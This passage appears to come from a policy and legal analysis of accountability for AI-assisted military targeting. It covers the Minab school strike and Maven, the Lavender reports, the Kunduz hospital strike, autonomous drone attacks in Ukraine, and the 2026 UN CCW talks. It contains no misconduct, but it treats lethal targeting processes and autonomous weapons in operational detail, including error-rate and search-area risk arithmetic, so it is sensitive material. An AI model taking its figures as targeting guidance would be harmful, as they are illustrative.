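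Amodei's answer is plausible, because a supplier may not see how the armed forces use its model on a classified network. But the company best placed to explain how the model fails may then be unable to investigate one of its most serious possible failures. A person's final approval is a safeguard only if that person can recognize what is wrong.

### From a target record to an approved strike

The table sets out, in simplified form, how a fixed target passes through a decision-support system. The exact sequence at Minab is not public.

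| Stage | What the software can do | What a person could check |
|---|---|---|
| Target record | Store the site's location, use and latest evidence | When did anyone last confirm what the building is used for? |
| Combination and ranking | Merge the record with other data and give it a priority | Does another database or a public map disagree? |
| Choice of weapon | Suggest a missile and an aim point, and estimate the damage | Who is likely to be inside at that hour? |
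| Approval | Present the package to a commander and a legal adviser | Is the site on the no-strike list, and how old is the main evidence? |
| Launch | Send the coordinates to the weapon | Has anything changed since approval? |

Analysts in the first two stages have the best chance of catching an outdated record because they can look at the underlying evidence. A commander at the approval stage usually sees a summary. If the summary describes the building as a naval facility, even a careful commander may rely on the wrong facts.

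Software can make this worse by making old information look new. Suppose Maven assembles a target package this morning from a record last checked in 2015, a satellite image from last week and a damage estimate from a minute ago. The package carries today's date and the image shows the building where the record puts it, but the fact that makes the building a lawful target is ten years old. A display could address this by showing the date of the oldest fact on which the attack depends.

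It could also compare each target with public maps. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automated check that does this and sends mismatches to a person. An enemy could register an ammunition store as a school, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look, not automatic removal from the list. The check would need few resources, and it might well have flagged the school at Minab.

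Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features, so they do not get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat that error faster. Before the strike, the Pentagon had also scaled back its office for protecting civilians, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), which left fewer people whose main job was to challenge such assumptions.

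### How long a review takes

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". Nobody has published how long anyone spent reviewing the targets in Iran, so the figures below only illustrate how much work it would take to review 1,000 targets in a day.

| Time per target | Total work | Reviewers needed, at eight hours each |
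|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 1 minute | 16.7 hours | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 |

At 20 seconds per target, one person could get through the whole list but would have time to read little more than the label. Ten minutes per target would be enough to check the date of the evidence, a public map and a recent image. That would take 21 reviewers, or 42 if two people check every target separately. This is a small number for a force with more than 100,000 Maven users, although few of those users are qualified to review targets.

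A force could save time by concentrating on doubtful cases. If an automated comparison with public maps flagged 50 of the 1,000 targets, seven people could divide those 50 among themselves and spend an hour on each within one working day.

These checks can be done before the day of the attack. A naval base stays where it is, unlike a missile launcher that has just come out of hiding and may move within minutes. Planners who expect to strike hundreds of fixed sites on the first day of a war can review them in the preceding weeks. For a target like the one at Minab, the time available for review therefore probably depended much more on staffing and planning decisions than on the enemy's speed.

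More review time helps only if the reviewer consults new information. Studying the same outdated record for ten minutes is much like what Colonel Klein did in 2009, when he called one informant seven times.

### Israel's Lavender system

The 20-second figure comes from reports about a different war, in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

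The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, because staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand before approving its wide use. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would remove hardly any of them, because a male teacher or police officer the software mistook for a militant would pass.

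The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack complied with international law and the military's own rules.

These positions are more compatible than they first appear. A database that cross-references sources can still produce a ranked list, and a written rule requiring an independent examination doesn't show how long analysts spent on each one. But the central figures rest on anonymous testimony, and no inquiry with access to the system's logs is publicly known to have confirmed or refuted them. The 2026 experiment with Israeli military personnel found no automation bias, but it didn't measure how analysts behaved in 2023, when they reportedly had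 long lists and little time.

A known error rate is difficult for criminal law to handle. If each name has a 90% chance of being correct, an officer who approves one attack can honestly say that the target was probably a militant. But if the officer approves 100 such attacks, the chance that every target is correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. The officer is practically certain to attack some civilians but does not know which attacks will do so. Criminal courts normally judge one attack at a time, so a test that requires certainty might clear the officer of every one. A recklessness test would work better, because approving a target after 20 seconds despite a known 10% error rate looks like taking a substantial risk without good reason.

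### The 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Crootof, who proposed war torts, compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed ten civilians in August 2021. The other, in October 2015, killed at least 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The hospital strike is the more useful comparison because Central Command published its investigation in April 2016, along with the consequences for those involved.

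An AC-130, a large aircraft with side-firing guns, was supporting American and Afghan troops trying to retake the city from the Taliban. The crew had taken off more than an hour early because of an emergency call, without the normal briefing. Nobody had loaded the no-strike list, which included the hospital, into the aircraft's systems. The crew could have received the information in flight, but a communications system failed.

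The troops wanted the crew to attack a building that the Taliban had captured. The crew moved the aircraft further away because they believed someone had fired a missile at it, and the distance made its targeting equipment less accurate. When they entered the coordinates, the equipment pointed to an open field. They then looked for a nearby building that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital, about 400 metres from the real target. The American commander on the ground, who authorised the attack, could not see either building.

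About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters, which had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates were on it. The attack lasted about half an hour. MSF staff telephoned American officials while it was happening, but the gunship had stopped firing by the time commanders understood the mistake.

The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands, removal from command, counselling and retraining. No one faced a criminal charge. General Joseph Votel, who then headed Central Command, said that the crew and the ground force had not known the building was a hospital, and that the term "war crime" was usually reserved for intentional acts. The investigators also took into account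 the equipment failures and the strain of several days of intense fighting.

Votel's explanation is reasonable for a war crime that requires intent, but it doesn't explain why nobody was charged with dereliction of duty, which requires only negligence. Headquarters staff had the list and the coordinates, and comparing the two appears to have been part of their job. The military may have thought reprimands were fairer because so many people and machines had failed. That is defensible for the crew, which had lost much of its information through no fault of its own, but less convincing for headquarters. MSF asked for an independent inquiry because it didn't think the military should judge itself.

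In both Kunduz and Minab, someone in the US government seems to have had information that could have prevented the attack, if the reports about the missed note are right. The mistake at Kunduz developed over about an hour in the middle of a battle, while the one at Minab may have been in a database for ten years.

### What each route would require over Minab

The UN mission attributed recklessness to the United States as a whole, but a criminal prosecutor would have to show what a particular analyst or commander knew. The strongest evidence would be a log showing that someone had opened the note about the school before the strike. A weaker case could be brought against a commander who attacked despite knowing that hundreds of records had gone unchecked for years, because that commander would have known of a risk somewhere on the list but perhaps not at this address. If the approving officer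 honestly believed that the building was a naval facility and had no warning, the 2015 decision suggests that American prosecutors would not bring a war-crimes charge. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, so a case there would probably require Iran to accept the court's jurisdiction.

For a dereliction charge, the prosecution must identify who had the duty to check. It might have been the analyst responsible for keeping the record current, the reviewer who passed it on, or the officer who decided how much time reviewers would have. A reviewer who was ordered to spend only 20 seconds per target would have a good defence, and the prosecution would have a stronger case against the officer who gave the order. If a course taught staff to operate Maven but not to check how old the evidence was, a reviewer could also argue that nobody had made that check part of the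 job. The unpublished investigation should show whether a written procedure required it.

The combat immunity that defeated the Flight 655 claims leaves the victims' families little prospect of suing the US government. To sue Palantir, they would have to identify a defect, such as a display that hid the age of a record or failed to show that two databases conflicted. The company could reply that the government had supplied the false information and approved the design. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Hencely* leaves more room for such a suit than *Koohi* did, but only over choices the government did not make. The families would also need classified records, which the government could refuse to release. To sue Anthropic, they would first have to prove that Claude had been used on this target.

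Iran's claim against the United States as a state looks strongest on the merits, because it depends on the customary duty to take feasible precautions and doesn't require proving any individual's guilt. If the school appeared in public listings and planners had weeks to prepare the first day's targets, it is hard to argue that checking was not feasible. The United States could answer that it followed a reasonable procedure and still made a mistake, but it would then have to reveal that procedure.

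Iran would also need a court that could hear its case, and the 1955 treaty of friendship that let it bring some earlier cases against the United States ended in 2019. A negotiated settlement or a voluntary payment is therefore more likely than a judgment. The United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed in the Kunduz hospital attack, compared with $150,000 or more for each Iranian victim of Flight 655. Iran negotiated the larger payments while it had a case pending at the International Court of Justice, whereas the Kunduz families had no case there.

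## Drones without a supervising operator and the UN talks

At Minab, several people could have caught the mistake before launch. With an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, the operator can also stop the attack after launch. The operator can't do this when a drone flies without a radio link, as some drones in Ukraine have reportedly done, so an inquiry can judge only what people did before launching it.

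### Two attacks in Ukraine

The first attack took place near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in about 2024. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that came down on a field and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI had identified the targets within an area that people had selected. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Ukraine reportedly used the swarm only once, as a test.

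Much of the public account depends on Kokhanovskyy, and manufacturers benefit when people believe their weapons work. No known public investigation has examined how the software recognised soldiers, who approved the launch or how long the drones searched.

His description raises a legal problem even if everyone in the field was a Russian soldier. Soldiers who surrender, or are too badly wounded to fight, become legally protected from attack, and a weapon that kills everyone in an area kills them too. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of violating this protection.

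The second attack killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on what Ukrainian investigators and other experts found in the wreckage of the Russian drone. The drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial computer that can run image-recognition software, and had no parts for remote piloting. Operators had programmed it to fly to the area, and the onboard AI reportedly chose its target.

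Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the operators had set the drone to destroy propane tanks. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

If that is right, the software may have selected the target its operators intended, a propane tank, and the drone may have hit a building on the way. A navigation fault would then have caused the deaths, and the most important decision would have been a human's choice to send the drone to a petrol station. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and becomes a lawful target only if it has a military use, such as supplying an army, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Neither account reports that this station met those conditions.

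If a prosecutor could show that someone knowingly chose a civilian petrol station as the target, they would hardly need to discuss AI. The International Criminal Court can hear cases about crimes on Ukrainian territory, although Russia is not a member. But the published accounts don't name the unit or the officer who approved the launch, and the physical evidence comes from one side in the war.

### Care before launch

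The duty to take precautions falls on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and it applies in full even when the weapon will be out of contact. If nobody can correct a mistake later, the people who launch the drone have to do more to prevent one. They control where the drone searches, how long it searches, and what it searches for, and these choices largely determine the risk.

Suppose a drone looks for army fuel trucks and mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian lorries for a fuel truck. Suppose also that 50 civilian lorries an hour pass through a small search area.

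| Search | Civilian lorries the drone sees | Chance that it attacks one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, small area | 8 | 0.8% |
| 2 hours, small area | 100 | 9.5% |
| 2 hours, an area four times as large with similar traffic | 400 | 33% |

The software is equally accurate in all three cases, but the third mission is about 40 times as dangerous to civilians as the first. These figures assume that no real army truck turns up first and that mistakes are independent of one another. In practice, mistakes may cluster. If the software confuses milk tankers with fuel trucks and the area contains a dairy, the risk could be far higher. Someone who knew about that weakness could choose a different area.

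An operator who launches such a drone therefore needs different training from one who watches a console. Quick reactions do not help after launch, so the operator needs to learn how the system fails and to recognise places where it is likely to fail. This includes faults in flight. For example, a drone that sometimes flies too low should not approach its target over an occupied building.

In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (2024), Leah West, a Canadian law professor and former army officer, lists what a commander should know before relying on AI to choose targets. The commander should know how many people or objects in the area have a doubtful status and how well the system tells lawful targets from others. The commander should also know how often the system's data is updated, how it weighs new information against old, and whether it holds back when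 a target is ambiguous. It is also useful to know whether the system can exclude places such as schools. For the petrol station, asking how many people or objects had a doubtful status might have been enough, because civilians use petrol stations all day.

Some facts about a target will change after launch, however carefully the commander checks them beforehand. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. A supervising operator might notice the change and call off the attack, but a drone without a link to an operator would have to recognise it unaided. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. That rule would exclude a petrol station, even while an army was using it.

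Others would go further and keep an operator involved throughout the flight. West describes the legal scholar Peter Margulies's proposal for "dynamic diligence", under which the unit would monitor the weapon continuously and be able to override it or shut it down at any time. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Elliot Winter, who teaches international law at Newcastle University, also favours constant supervision with the power to intervene. A drone with no link to an operator could not meet either standard.

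However, armed forces often remove the link because the enemy can jam it. If every drone had to turn away on losing contact, a jammer would defeat the whole fleet. This objection is strong where few civilians are present, such as at sea or over abandoned trenches, but much weaker in a town, where the danger to residents more easily justifies losing a drone. A sensible rule could require drones to abort when they lose contact over populated areas but allow them to continue elsewhere, within tight limits of time and place.

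### Command responsibility without a subordinate

Prosecutors might try to use command responsibility against a superior who should have prevented a drone's attack. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders liable for crimes by "forces under his or her effective command and control". Prosecutors must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard is close to negligence, so prosecutors avoid much of the difficulty of proving intent.

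But Article 28 holds a superior liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one, because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. The operator who launched the drone could be the subordinate, but if the operator honestly thought it would find tanks, there is probably no war crime for any superior to answer for.

Article 28 still applies when a person misuses the weapon. If a lieutenant repeatedly sends drones to attack a market and the colonel ignores the reports, the colonel can be liable in the ordinary way.

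One response is to treat the commander who launches the drone as the attacker. The drone is then a weapon, like a missile, and the commander is responsible for the decision to use it. West calls this direct command responsibility and thinks the supposed accountability gap is "overblown". She would ask whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, used it lawfully and for its intended purpose, and acted properly if something went wrong.

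This seems right for a commander who deliberately chooses an unlawful target or knows that the drone cannot tell civilians from soldiers, but it is less convincing for a careless one. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and it makes attacking civilians a war crime only if the attack on them is intentional. A commander who expected the drone to hit a tank would often have the same defence as Colonel Klein at Kunduz.

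West argues that commanders break the law of war if they use an AI system that identifies targets less well than their own staff could in the same situation, even if no civilian is harmed. She may be right about their duties, but breaching them is not automatically a crime. She also accepts that nobody is criminally liable for an unforeseeable hardware or software failure, although the state may still have to pay.

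How much a force can foresee depends partly on how much it tests. If Russian engineers had flown the drone around buildings before July, they might have discovered that it sometimes failed to clear them. A force should not escape blame just because it never ran the test that would have revealed the fault.

The other reply is to create a new offence of launching an autonomous weapon without the required precautions. For example, it could cover an officer who set no time limit, or who used the drone in conditions where nobody had tested it. The prosecution would not have to prove that the officer expected anyone in particular to die. Arizona's endangerment offence, to which the Uber test driver pleaded guilty, is similar, though it requires recklessness.

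A practical advantage of such an offence is that much of the evidence would exist before takeoff. The mission settings would show the search area and duration, and test reports would show what the force knew. The offence could also apply when a dangerous launch hurt nobody. Iran's military court, by contrast, based its heaviest sentence partly on the consequences of the missile launch.

Commanders could reasonably object to an offence that required "appropriate" precautions, since they might not learn what that meant until their trial. The offence would need specific limits, and it should apply mainly to whoever sets or approves them, because a junior operator may only be loading someone else's settings. Countries could write it into their own military law without waiting for a change to the Rome Statute, and such a change would bind only the members that accepted it.

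These two replies can work together. Commanders who knowingly attack civilians should be charged with war crimes whatever weapon they use, and the new offence could cover careless launches. Neither would help much if nobody could identify the person who approved the mission.

### What the UN experts agreed

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted a report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report sets out elements that a future agreement could contain, but it is not itself a treaty.

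The experts' description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do, not on its main purpose. Just before the group adopted the report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how this applies to groups of targets, according to a United Nations transcript. Personnel who pick out a particular formation have chosen a specific group, but if they give the system a category and it decides which objects belong, the weapon counts as autonomous. A drone that looks for any propane tank in an area would therefore seem to fit the description.

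The chair's emphasis on capability may also mean that air-defence systems such as Patriot are included, even when a crew uses them semi-automatically. But the experts left open the possibility of excluding some types of system later.

#### Human control

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should ensure that those responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. These are the right things to limit when nobody can intervene after launch. But the draft gave no figures, so a state could set a limit of 20 minutes or 20 hours and claim to have complied.

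The draft also required a way to deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. Because the clause said "and/or", a drone with no link to an operator could satisfy it with a timer that destroys the drone after an hour, even though nobody could stop it from hitting a bus in the tenth minute.

By the end of the talks, the chair and Türkiye were using the phrase "control and human judgment". Because "human" comes after "control", it may describe only the judgment, so a state could argue that software can provide some of the control. Türkiye also stated on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Under that reading, a commander could probably meet the requirement by making a sound decision before launch.

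#### Training

Under the December draft, states should provide guidance, training and instructions for operators and for those in the chain of command. Personnel should learn the "capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions" in the circumstances in which they expect to use them. A separate clause called for measures to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". None of these clauses set a test or required personnel to practise with wrong targets.

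A late change weakened the related clause on understanding. The December version asked states to ensure that commanders and operators understood the weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. The new wording would ask states to ensure only that these things can be understood. On 3 September the chair explained that understanding was "difficult to ensure", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session.

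No state can guarantee what a soldier understands, so the chair had a point. But a state can test soldiers and keep those who fail away from the weapon. Under the new wording, an army might comply by writing a clear manual, even if its drone crews had never read it. States should not compromise on what operators understand when those operators cannot correct a mistake after launch.

#### Accountability

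According to the December draft, people and states remain responsible for their decisions because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of command, and must have effective ways to investigate incidents. This rules out the excuse that the drone decided, but it does not identify the person at fault, and neither does the US Senate draft's "ultimate human responsibility". It also does not change the mental element that a criminal court would require.

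The chair later shortened one of the final paragraphs to avoid "interfering in internal matters". He also removed a paragraph against states making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Some delegations had objected to the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

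Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the adopted report is a good start but fails in the situation most like Zaporizhzhia. The report covers human control before and during deployment, but once an enemy jams the drone, only the choices made before launch can matter for liability. The operators may never have seen the object the drone attacks. They "selected a target category, not a victim", he writes, and it may be impossible to find out afterwards what the drone detected. He also objects that the report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

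He is right that an unobserved flight makes the drone's choice hard to investigate. But decisions made before launch can support a case if the rules require people to record and justify them. Investigators could load the same software and mission settings into a simulator and measure how often the software selects civilian objects. The report's larger weakness is that its limits are too vague to tell when a commander has exceeded them.

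Rules on company responsibility should also distinguish between suppliers. Nvidia sells its computers for many uses and may know nothing about a particular drone. The developer who trained the drone to recognise propane tanks can much more easily know when it will fail, and should have to tell the armed force. If the developer is part of that force, as may happen in wartime, the state would bear the cost anyway.

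### The decision of 21 November

The expert report left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Russia had already said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. Austria wanted negotiations on a binding protocol and warned that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. It also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the expert text at the last minute.

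Some countries held positions between wanting a treaty and wanting no human control. France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows partly autonomous ones under "appropriate control" by a commander, according to AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). The United States prefers voluntary rules. Türkiye joined the consensus on the report but insisted that it not become the basis for a binding agreement.

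The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block a treaty mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported such a protocol or were open to negotiating one. The United States and Russia were among the states that opposed the mandate.

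The parties instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will not decide whether it should be binding until the drafting is finished. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" the instrument, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows under regulation. His government called the outcome a "significant step forward". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

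Both reactions are understandable. The group's task is now to produce an instrument, not just to exchange views again. But drafters may struggle to agree on precise wording when they don't know whether it will bind anyone. States that oppose a treaty have a reason to keep the text vague in case it becomes law, while supporters may give up detail to win them over. A clause on operator training could end up very vague, because almost everyone supports training in general but few governments want outsiders to judge their own training.

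Even an ambitious agreement may not cover cases like Minab. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow" because it left out much of the AI that armed forces already use to find targets. The new rules might therefore not apply to a person who takes 20 seconds to approve a list from an AI decision-support system.

### The Political Declaration and JSP 936

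Two existing documents give more detail about people who approve the use of AI. The United States developed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and 54 states had endorsed it by September 2024, according to West. It is not legally binding, but it covers AI decision-support systems as well as weapons.

Under one of its measures, states should train people who "use or approve the use" of military AI to understand a system's capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments in context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This is better than the UN experts' later wording on understanding because it concerns what people learn. It also connects training to a known human error and clearly includes the officer who approves a drone mission, who may be the last person able to prevent a mistake.

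Another measure in the declaration calls for "appropriate care", a phrase that also appears in the Pentagon's directive. West interprets this as a conscious decision based on the system's function, the person's training, the target, the surroundings and the law of war. These factors give an inquiry useful questions to ask, but neither the declaration nor the directive defines how much care is enough.

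West's standard for training is more demanding than the declaration's. She wants soldiers to learn the system first, then use it in small units solving problems under stress, and finally practise in larger simulations that resemble the battlefield. Engineers must train the AI on similar conditions. She also wants units to investigate and punish misuse predictably, so that soldiers refuse unlawful launches and report any they see.

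Britain has put comparable principles into JSP 936, an internal directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. The directive applies the ministry's existing ethical principles, one of which requires "relevant individuals" to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. Designers must build in ways to make this understanding possible. This places some of the burden on the people who make the system, whereas the Political Declaration's training measure concentrates on those who use or approve it.

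JSP 936 also gives senior officers named responsibility for AI within the main parts of the ministry. That could help an inquiry find out who accepted a weak course or a poorly tested system. Britain can enforce the directive on its own staff without waiting for the UN talks. But "appropriate understanding" is a flexible standard, and a senior officer in London will not usually choose a drone's search area. For an inquiry to review that choice, the ministry would also need to record who set the area and time limit for each mission, and what that person knew about the drone's faults.
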